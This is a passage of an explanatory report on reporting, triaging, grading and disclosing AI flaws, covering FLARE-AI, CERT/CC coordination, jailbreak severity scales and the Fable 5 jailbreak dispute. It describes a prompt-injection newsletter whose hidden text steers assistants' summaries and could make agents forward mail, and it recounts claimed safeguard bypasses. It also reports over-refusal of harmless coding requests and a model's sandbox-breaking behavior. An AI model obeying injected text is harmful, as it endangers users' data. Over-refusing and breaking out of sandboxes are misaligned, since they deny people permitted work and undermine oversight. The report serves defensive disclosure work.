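All of these arguments are partly right, because no single change is enough. Removing invisible text stops this newsletter but not one that has its instruction in visible text. Retraining makes the models obey strangers less often, but probably doesn't stop them from doing so entirely. A confirmation step can keep an agent from forwarding mail on a stranger's orders, but it doesn't keep the penguins out of the summaries. A vendor can therefore do its own part, close the report in good faith and still leave its users open to attack.

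The student has six parties to tell and may not know who most of them are. The help-desk tool's website might not name its model, let alone its connector. Dozens of other products may use the connector, and its maintainer can't easily warn their makers, since anyone can download open-source code without leaving a name. If the maintainer fixes the connector first, in a public code repository, attackers can learn from the fix what to try on any product that hasn't installed it yet.

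People often report an AI flaw to only one vendor. Lauren McIlvenny of CERT/CC's parent institute told Carnegie Mellon University that someone who spots a problem in one system isn't checking all the vendors and integrators for the same weakness.

### What twelve reporting systems ask for

The student might have to fill in six different forms to notify everyone. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases of AI failures. The forms required from four to as many as 20 answers, and MITRE's had 53 fields including optional ones. Only three systems let reporters remain anonymous.

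Eight of the 12 forms surveyed had some process for coordinating with other organizations, including forms at all three AI companies. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. They suspect that competitive incentives are the reason. The survey describes most of the forms as they were in the second half of 2025, and some arrangements, such as Anthropic's on HackerOne, have changed since.

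Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers, and others came from universities, coordinators, child-safety groups and bounty platforms. The survey and the consultations pointed to five problems:

- Reporting channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and even fewer knew about coordinators.
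- Organizations accept different flaws and classify them in ways that don't translate from one form to another.
- Forms take effort to complete and still omit details that engineers need. Recipients said that they set priorities partly by whether a flaw is already public, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked about that.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on.
- Few forms explain what to do when the evidence is itself illegal to possess, as with sexual images of children.

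Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. They didn't time anyone, but the estimate is believable for forms of this length.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, which the same team released on July 1, 2026, replaces the separate forms with one. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which of four types the report is. The penguin newsletter has harmed nobody but would be useful to an attacker, so it becomes a vulnerability report. The faulty summary of a doctor's letter would become a hazard report, or an incident report if it had already harmed a patient.

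The form then shows only the questions that fit the case. Six answers are required, and a reporter with more to tell can fill in up to 30 fields. When the reporter selects a product, the form displays links to the vendor's policies, which help the reporter argue that the behavior breaks one of them. Longpre and colleagues changed that part's label from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original wording seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

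The result is a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information so that the recipient's software can sort it. FLARE-AI can also convert the file into the formats that CERT/CC and other bodies use. On the last screen, it suggests recipients based on the systems and harms in the report, and the reporter decides who gets a copy. Reporters who would rather handle the correspondence themselves can download the file instead.

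By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report on its own server, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws. This may be hard to maintain as the service grows. The paper's technical appendix describes ways for recipients to retrieve reports and export them in bulk, which would require someone to store them.

If the reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the form stops and directs them to the appropriate authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime. Child-safety groups had suggested letting the reporter also file a cleaned version that named the affected model without the illegal material. The published design blocks the report entirely, so the reporter needs another way to alert the developer.

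FLARE-AI is better suited to a jailbreak that works on several well-known models than to the penguin newsletter. It suggests recipients based on the systems the reporter names, so it would not find a connector the student had never heard of. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work flaws that spread through programming interfaces, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or shared training data.

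There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI helps. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had found before, and the team fixed the problems the researchers ran into, such as unclear terms and missing "unknown" options. The tests didn't measure whether more people would report flaws, vendors would sort reports faster, or shared flaws would get fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues list all of this as work still to do. Making reports easier to send could even slow vendors down, because one weak report could now reach a dozen of them. Some of the researchers consulted also worried that near-identical prompts would flood the system.

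FLARE-AI's usefulness also depends heavily on which organizations receive its reports. Longpre and colleagues write that several organizations have committed to connect their systems to it. At launch, however, Zhu and colleagues called the service a demo and said it delivered reports to only a few organizations. No AI vendor appears to have announced since then that it accepts reports through FLARE-AI.

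### When CERT/CC steps in

CERT/CC staff review the FLARE-AI reports they receive and, if they think a report warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

CERT/CC brings the parties together in a shared online case on a system called VINCE. CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions* gives speed and trust as reasons for putting everyone in one place, where vendors can talk directly instead of through a coordinator. The reporter normally joins too and can use a pseudonym. Every vendor in the case can read the original report, so the student shouldn't include anything meant for only one of them.

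According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, each vendor marks itself as affected, unaffected or unknown and can add a statement. These appear in the published notice once the coordinators approve them, and the coordinators can add their own comments. In the penguin case, the public might read six statements that each blamed somebody else. CERT/CC can't make any of the six vendors change their code, but a vendor may think harder about denying responsibility if its customers will see that denial next to five others.

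If CERT/CC tries and fails to get a response from a vendor, it can publish without the vendor, according to its *Reporter FAQ*. It usually aims to publish 45 days after its first attempt to make contact. It will negotiate over that date, and it may publish earlier if there is significant evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

CERT/CC doesn't take every case, however. According to a September 2025 copy of its *Coordination Triage Decisions*, it can decline a report, track it without acting, or coordinate. It normally declines if the flaw is already public or if nobody has contacted a vendor yet. It makes an exception in either situation when the flaw affects several vendors, is highly useful to attackers, and could significantly affect public safety. The student should therefore write to the vendors first.

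Once that has happened, CERT/CC decides what to do with a credible report of a non-public flaw based mainly on how many vendors the flaw affects and whether they respond. It also rates how useful the flaw is to an attacker, from "laborious" through "efficient" to "super effective".

| Vendors affected | Responding? | CERT/CC's usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Decline or track |
| One | No | Coordinate, but only track if the flaw is laborious to use and the safety impact is minimal |
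| Several | Yes | Coordinate if the flaw is super effective; otherwise track if the safety impact is significant and decline if it is minimal |
| Several | No | Coordinate |

These rules handle silence better than they handle vendors that blame each other. If all six parties in the penguin case promptly replied that the flaw was someone else's, they would seem to count as responding. Because penguin remarks have minimal safety impact, CERT/CC would then decline the case unless its analysts rated the flaw "super effective". They might, since anyone can send the same hidden text to thousands of mailboxes. If all six had ignored the student, CERT/CC would have taken the case regardless of that rating.

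An analyst could reasonably treat six denials as a failure to cooperate, and the student can ask the analyst to do so. A reporter can get CERT/CC to reconsider a closed case by adding a comment with new technical details or news that a vendor's cooperation has changed. The status "closed" is ambiguous because CERT/CC uses it both for reports it has declined and for cases it has finished.

On September 17, 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, launched VINCE-NT, a replacement for VINCE that it hosts itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CISA planned to move active cases to VINCE-NT within weeks. CERT/CC's instructions describe the older system, and FLARE-AI's developers built their connection to it. It is unclear whether reports sent through that connection now reach VINCE-NT.

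CERT/CC was still publishing notices about shared flaws in November. One of them, *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), describes a mismatch that resembles the penguin problem. Apple's file system can treat two spellings of a file name, such as one with "ß" and one with "ss", as the same file, while some archive tools and other programs treat them as different. An attacker could use the second spelling to get past a program's checks and overwrite a protected file. One could blame either the file system or the programs. In its title, CERT/CC attributes the vulnerability to the programs' vendors, several of which have issued patches.

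### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Ordinary coordination works less well for a jailbreak that produces only forbidden text. CERT/CC's last way to put pressure on a vendor is to publish the flaw, and publishing a working method for getting weapons instructions could do more harm than the vendor's silence.

Several groups have proposed a body specifically for AI flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standard reports to everyone affected. HackerOne endorsed a central hub partly because a flaw in one AI system can carry over to others, as its legal chief, Cohen, and one of its engineers, Sherrets, wrote in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

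Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would also judge reports and pay for them. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from three companies. The clearinghouse would already have checked the researcher's identity and agreed terms of confidentiality. It would grade the jailbreak against a standard that all the leading AI companies had helped write, and outside specialists would check whether the models' answers were dangerous. It would then notify the three companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. It could also keep a shared set of example attacks for the companies to train their filters on. After the embargo, the researcher could publish with credit and would receive a bounty funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they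 were and how long the fixes took.

This would remove two obstacles for the researcher. A company could no longer decide alone how severe its own flaw is, and a researcher who had signed a confidentiality agreement with one company would no longer be unsure whether they were allowed to tell the others.

But a store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for theft. Longpre and colleagues warn of this danger for any central collection, and it is worse for the proposed clearinghouse than for FLARE-AI. The clearinghouse would have to see the prompts and at least some of the dangerous answers to grade them, and keep examples for training filters. Old entries could remain useful to a thief, because a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. CERT/CC has handled unpublished software flaws for decades, so organizations can manage this kind of risk, but software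 bug reports don't normally include instructions for making a weapon. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting the answers once its specialists had graded them.

Participation would also be voluntary for the AI companies. They would pay the bounties, help write the standard and make the fixes, and any of them could leave if the published figures became embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that FLARE-AI depends on companies' willingness to engage, and they expect pressure from liability and regulation to increase it. But they also suggest that fear of lawsuits may help explain vendors' silence, and the same fear could keep companies from joining.

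An industry alliance formed on July 27, 2026, offers an early but weak sign of how the companies might respond. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the alliance was drafting a confidential channel called SAFE, through which organizations could report AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses, and the alliance would then notify the affected parties. By August 4 it had more than 120 members, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Visa, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It was only eight days old, so their absence may have meant little.

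### Sharing agreements and official rules

AI companies can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave present the agreement as a means of sharing jailbreak data and defenses and don't mention any duty to pass on a particular report. They ask members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it, which suggests that outsiders can't currently tell. An agreement among model developers also wouldn't by itself get a report to the connector's maintainer or to a small company that makes a travel planner.

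The US government has its own "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which is easy to confuse with the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs the Treasury and other departments to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. Participation is voluntary. The section on the clearinghouse doesn't require any company to report anything, and doesn't mention jailbreaks or other flaws in models.

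The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle, and the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. The "AI" in its description refers mainly to the use of AI to find flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle checks AI-generated vulnerability reports, removes duplicates and discloses the flaws through VINCE. CISA told people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE directly. In the penguin case, the connector's handling of hidden text could qualify as a software vulnerability, but a model's tendency to follow that text fits the category less clearly.

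Companies that share information through Gold Eagle may have some legal protection under a 2015 law on cybersecurity information. When Wiley Rein published its alert on September 3, the law was due to expire at the end of September unless Congress renewed it. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, although Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first.

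Official guidance may help more when a small vendor has no reporting channel. In July 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and partners in other countries published advice for software makers and online services on setting up disclosure programs. It suggests that a company can use an outside coordinator such as CISA alongside or instead of its own program, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026). If the travel planner's maker followed that advice, the student would at least have somewhere to report the flaw.

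Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure processes, and that the NIS 2 directive requires the same of organizations that run critical infrastructure. They also point out that the EU AI Act requires reports of incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Under their definition of an incident, this requirement would not cover a dangerous flaw that a researcher had demonstrated only on test accounts, even if every product using the same connector had it. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for European regulators, though some of the organizations it sends reports to can forward them.

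## How does a vendor decide whether a report matters and whether the flaw is fixed?

Someone who reports a flaw to the right company still has to convince an engineer who hasn't seen the failure. Take the assistant that sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarizes a doctor's letter. Suppose a nurse catches it telling a patient to take a medicine that the letter says to avoid. She runs the same letter five more times, and all five summaries are correct. If she reports the error anyway, the vendor has to find out whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and, some weeks later, whether it has gone away.

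### From acknowledgment to closure

The vendor first acknowledges the report, ideally with a case number and a way to add details later. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

An engineer then tries to reproduce the failure. For a website bug, this often means following the reporter's steps once, but for the nurse's letter it means running the same text many times, on the same model and through the same product.

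The engineer also checks for duplicates. Two software reports are duplicates if they lead to the same faulty code, but a model's flaw can't be traced to a line of code, so duplicates are harder to identify. Suppose another user writes that the assistant turned "no known allergies" into "known allergies". If the engineer treats the two reports as unrelated, the vendor may mistake one serious problem with negation for two minor ones. With jailbreaks, the vendor may learn that two differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness only when one fix stops both. Whether a report counts as a duplicate matters to reporters because bounties generally pay only the first person to report a flaw.

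The vendor then rates the report's severity, which determines how soon the report is handled and often the size of the reward. The vendor can start with a quick mitigation, such as a warning on every medical summary, while slower work on the model continues. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, so few reports will qualify.

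The engineer then retests the nurse's letter, some variations on it, and ordinary letters that the fix might have spoiled. When the vendor finally closes the case, "closed" can mean that it fixed the flaw, merged the report with another, ruled it out of scope, accepted the risk, or could not reproduce the failure. The nurse should ask which, because she can help if the vendor could not reproduce it.

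In practice, triage staff quickly assess a report's likely severity before they spend a day trying to reproduce the flaw. They will make more attempts to reproduce a possible medication error than a trivial mistake, and more attempts if the report looks credible.

### How many tries are enough?

Flaws in AI systems often involve chance, which makes them harder to classify, report and even fix, as Piao and colleagues note. Suppose the assistant drops the "not" in 5 percent of runs. The chance of *n* correct summaries in a row is then 0.95^*n*. The nurse's five correct summaries prove very little, because she would get five in a row 77 percent of the time even with the flaw present. An engineer who tries ten times has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no failure and wrongly closing the case as "could not reproduce".

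If the failure occurs in 5 percent of runs, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is 0.95^*n*. The engineer therefore needs 14 runs for at least an even chance of seeing it and 59 for a 95 percent chance.

| Failure rate per run | Runs for an even chance of seeing it once | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the engineer's setup has the same failure rate as the nurse's. If the nurse used a hospital's app and the engineer uses the bare model, the engineer's failure rate may be zero, in which case neither 59 runs nor 5,000 would reproduce the failure.

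A useful report therefore gives the engineer what they need to recreate the conditions and to decide how long to keep trying. An invented example for the nurse's case might read:

> I tested Assistant version 3.1 in the web app on October 14, with default settings and memory off. I had it summarize the attached made-up letter 120 times, each in a new conversation. Seven summaries told the patient to take the medicine, although the letter says not to. When I changed "do not take" to "avoid", none of 120 summaries got it wrong.

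The version and date matter because the vendor may have changed the model since. The access route matters because the website, the programming interface and another company's product can use different instructions and filters with the same model. Settings include the degree of randomness, any connected tools, and memory of earlier conversations. If the failure appears only after several exchanges, the engineer needs all of them. The reporter should also say what counted as a failure, since two people may disagree about a vague summary.

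Counts are more useful than a percentage. One failure in 20 runs and 50 in 1,000 are both 5 percent, but the first is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1 to 25 percent, and the second with a rate of roughly 4 to 7 percent.

Reporters can also mislead themselves by trying many letters and singling out one that fails. Suppose every letter goes wrong 2 percent of the time and someone tries 40 different letters once each. There is a 55 percent chance that at least one will fail, and that letter will seem more likely to cause failures than the others even though it isn't. The remedy is to run the failing letter again several times and report the new counts separately from the first result.

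The same arithmetic applies after a fix. If the engineer runs the letter 59 times without an error, the old 5 percent error rate is unlikely, but the rate could still be 1 percent. Ruling out 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 clean runs. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean runs the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the assistant summarizes a million such letters a month, a 1 percent rate means 10,000 wrong summaries, so a vendor that reports a flaw as fixed ought to state how high the error rate could still be.

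### Why software severity scores fit badly

Most software vendors rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily someone can exploit the flaw with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw that damages none of the three scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon would therefore score the same as the one that makes the quizmaster reveal the answers.

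CVSS works better for a prompt injection that sends out a user's mail, but it has no field for how often the attack succeeds. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be rated low or high.

Even for ordinary software, the CVSS score has lost some standing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay from July 2026, argues that the score ignores whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. CISA has replaced CVSS-based deadlines for US federal agencies with a decision process that considers more factors.

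Microsoft produced a guide for sorting security problems in machine learning (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), and in August 2023 it introduced the severity table for AI systems that it still used in 2025 (Microsoft, 2023). The company wanted to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing a flaw's impact. A November 2024 copy of the table rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains.

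| Effect of the injected instructions | Rating |
|---|---|
| The attacker takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges, and the user doesn't have to click anything | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
| The attacker only influences what the model writes | Content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |

The rating depends on what the reporter has demonstrated as well as on the flaw, so the penguin newsletter could fall in any of these rows. As the student found it, it is a content issue. If the student shows on test accounts that the same method can forward a message without a click, the rating becomes critical, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

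Microsoft rates tampering with a model's training as critical if the model's decisions or output reach other users, and low if they affect only the attacker. For attacks that extract information, the rating depends on how confidential the information is. Extracting another user's confidential input is rated important, and extracting input that was already public is rated low. Extracting the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, is out of scope whatever it contains. The dropped "not" has no row in the table because it didn't involve an attack. Microsoft assesses harmful text separately, so the table is little help in telling a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one.

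0DIN, a bounty program, scores jailbreaks out of ten. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40 percent of the score to the share of vendors and models the technique works on, and the rest to its flexibility across subjects and the danger of the output. A jailbreak that works on one vendor out of five and one model out of ten can't score above 6.65, even if its output is as dangerous as possible. This weighting makes sense for a program comparing techniques across the industry, but it can understate how serious a jailbreak is for the one vendor affected.

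### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak took a widely used model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave a small number of trusted organizations access to Mythos 5 for defensive work through Project Glasswing, and offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that screened for dangerous cybersecurity requests. It set the classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

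Before the release, company staff, private firms and the US and British governments had tested these safeguards for a total of thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's own model card recorded a jailbreak by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute built it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently didn't count it as universal.

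Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centered on this kind of demonstration code, which security teams also use to understand and fix flaws (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The US government learned of the report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*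 (2026).

The two sides described the finding very differently. The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak, and CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all previously known. The company agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that a general standard of recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases.

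Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon paper. She reports in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws and did much of the work by hand. She thinks the model gave them ordinary defensive help, and that removing this ability would make it worse at fixing bugs. She knows the field well and gave details that others could check against the paper, but Anthropic had chosen her and sent her the paper privately. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the order. Their support is weaker evidence about the finding itself, since by Moussouris's account her colleagues had not yet read the paper. Senator Warner questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic.

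Anthropic's strongest evidence came from running the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the Amazon researchers had found a real gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but an attacker would have gained almost nothing from it.

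Anthropic closed the gap anyway. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned with the new classifier on July 1. The figure of over 99 percent blocked is for the specific technique in Amazon's report. If each attempt still had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

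The new classifier's extra refusals of harmless coding requests partly support Moussouris's warning. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The Resilient Cyber essay reports that this happened when Fable 5 was asked for recent research on jailbreaks. In July, Moussouris was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stopped defenders. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the successor model, Fable 5.2, blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If they are, much of what Fable 5 blocked was harmless.

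### Pliny's claim

A separate dispute began within days of Fable 5's launch, when a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed the model's safeguards and obtained sensitive material on cybersecurity and chemistry. He also posted what he said was the model's system prompt, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the posted outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and others contained general information that was already public. The company found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to get truly dangerous content.

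Outsiders can't settle this from screenshots because, unlike Anthropic, they can't look up which model produced an answer. Fable 5 can hand a blocked request to an older model, so a user might honestly mistake the older model's answer for Fable 5's. Anyone reporting a jailbreak in such a system should record which model answered as well as which one they selected. Someone who talks a model out of a refusal but gets only harmless text has found a jailbreak in the usual sense, but not in the sense Anthropic used with SecurityWeek.

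### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it said that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. It began drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic then published an early draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

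| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

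The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Graders can raise it, for instance when no fix is available soon or when the output reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

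Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a database attack like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that a huge number of programs used. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have been rated severe. If a model produced the same output today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A rating therefore needs a date, and a vendor that takes three months to grade a report may assign a lower level than it would have on the first day.

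A jailbreak's severity score falls if its output is already public and rises if the technique is public. A reporter who keeps the technique secret therefore lowers the score of their own finding. This scoring is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be a poor basis for setting a reward.

The treatment of retries is less convincing. A jailbreak that works one time in 20 scores lower on ease of weaponization, but that criterion is supposed to measure human effort, and an attacker can automate the retries. Resilient Cyber also points out that the criteria leave out what the model can reach. The same jailbreak is far worse in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The essay favors a broader scale from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. Its author discloses that he helped found that project.

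Under this draft, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain. CNAS had published its own four criteria on June 26, before Anthropic announced the draft, and it too rated a jailbreak as less severe if the capability was already available elsewhere. This weakens the suspicion that Anthropic, which wrote its criteria weeks after the recall, designed them to vindicate itself. CNAS also considered whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange and into long tasks that an agent carries out alone, which the CJS draft doesn't score separately.

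*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system, modeled on CVSS, that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale would make it harder for one company to call a jailbreak critical while another calls it trivial, although someone would still have to assign the scores.

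### Should vendors grade reports about themselves?

At present, the vendor usually decides whether a report matters and whether the flaw is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that AI companies often grade jailbreaks against rubrics that reporters can't see, and that a finding one company treats as top severity might barely interest another. They also think companies have a motive to grade low, because companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that message. They write that companies dispute severity, set the timetable for fixes alone and don't guarantee that they will act, even when the report comes from FAR.AI, Gleave's own organization.

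This shows that the incentive exists, but not how often it changes a grade. Reporters have the opposite incentive, especially where the reward depends on severity. An outsider who receives a low grade can't tell whether it is fair or just convenient for the vendor. The problem extends beyond jailbreak reports. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

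Barton-Cooper and Gleave's first remedy is a published rubric detailed enough for a biologist or security expert to tell whether a submission meets it. The CJS draft is a step toward such a rubric for cyberattacks. An outsider can even partly check capability gain by giving the same task to other public models, as Anthropic did. This check is much harder for biological weapons, because judging the answers takes specialists and the answers themselves may be dangerous.

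They also want reporters to be able to appeal a grade to an independent expert, who would apply the rubric to the submission. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the overruling would appear in published statistics. This would be a small burden for a company that grades fairly. It would help the nurse less, because the expert can only apply a rubric, and existing rubrics mostly concern attacks.

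Others would move the grading out of the companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually give it to their proposed clearinghouse. Resilient Cyber would have a body such as OWASP maintain the scale, arguing that people wouldn't trust software vendors to run their own scoring system either. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each serious jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry, and match the government's response to the result.

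Outside graders can be wrong too. In June the government in effect graded a jailbreak as serious enough for a recall. Anthropic disagreed and complained that it had received neither written evidence nor a transparent process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave designed their appeal for researchers whose reports a company has graded too low, but a company would also need a way to appeal when a government grades a flaw as more serious than it is.

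## When may the reporter publish, and how much?

A reporter who gets an unfair grade, or no answer at all, can still go public. Most vendors ask for an embargo first, so that attackers don't hear of the flaw before a fix exists, but then the people at risk don't hear of it either. A law firm that knew about the penguin newsletter could disconnect the assistant from its lawyers' mail the same afternoon, but during an embargo the firm doesn't know to do so.

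An embargo works only while attackers don't find the flaw themselves and everyone who knows about it keeps quiet. In October 2026, for example, the PHP flaws leaked early. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that some attacker finds the flaw, the chance that none finds it in three months is 0.95^3, or 86 percent. If the monthly chance is 30 percent, the three-month figure is 34 percent, and even a one-month embargo fails three times in ten.

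Those rates are invented, but Google and Anthropic both think the real rate has risen. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that attackers now find and exploit bugs faster with language models, and that several parties are more likely to discover the same bug. Her team, Project Zero, now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The PHP flaws are an example of rediscovery. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the security firm Calif found one with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

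Google and Anthropic both announced changes to their disclosure policies in November 2026. Google's Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 more to install the patch, a timeline that Silvanovich now calls "clearly insufficient". Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting January 1, 2027. Both policies cover flaws the companies find in other people's software.

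### Does 90 days suit an AI flaw?

Software vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, Google's Project Zero (2019, since updated) had reported 2,131 flaws under such a deadline and published only 95 without a patch. Since 2015, when it began to allow a short grace period, vendors had fixed about 85 percent within the original 90 days. The deadline probably helped, although vendors also find a report from Google harder to ignore than most.

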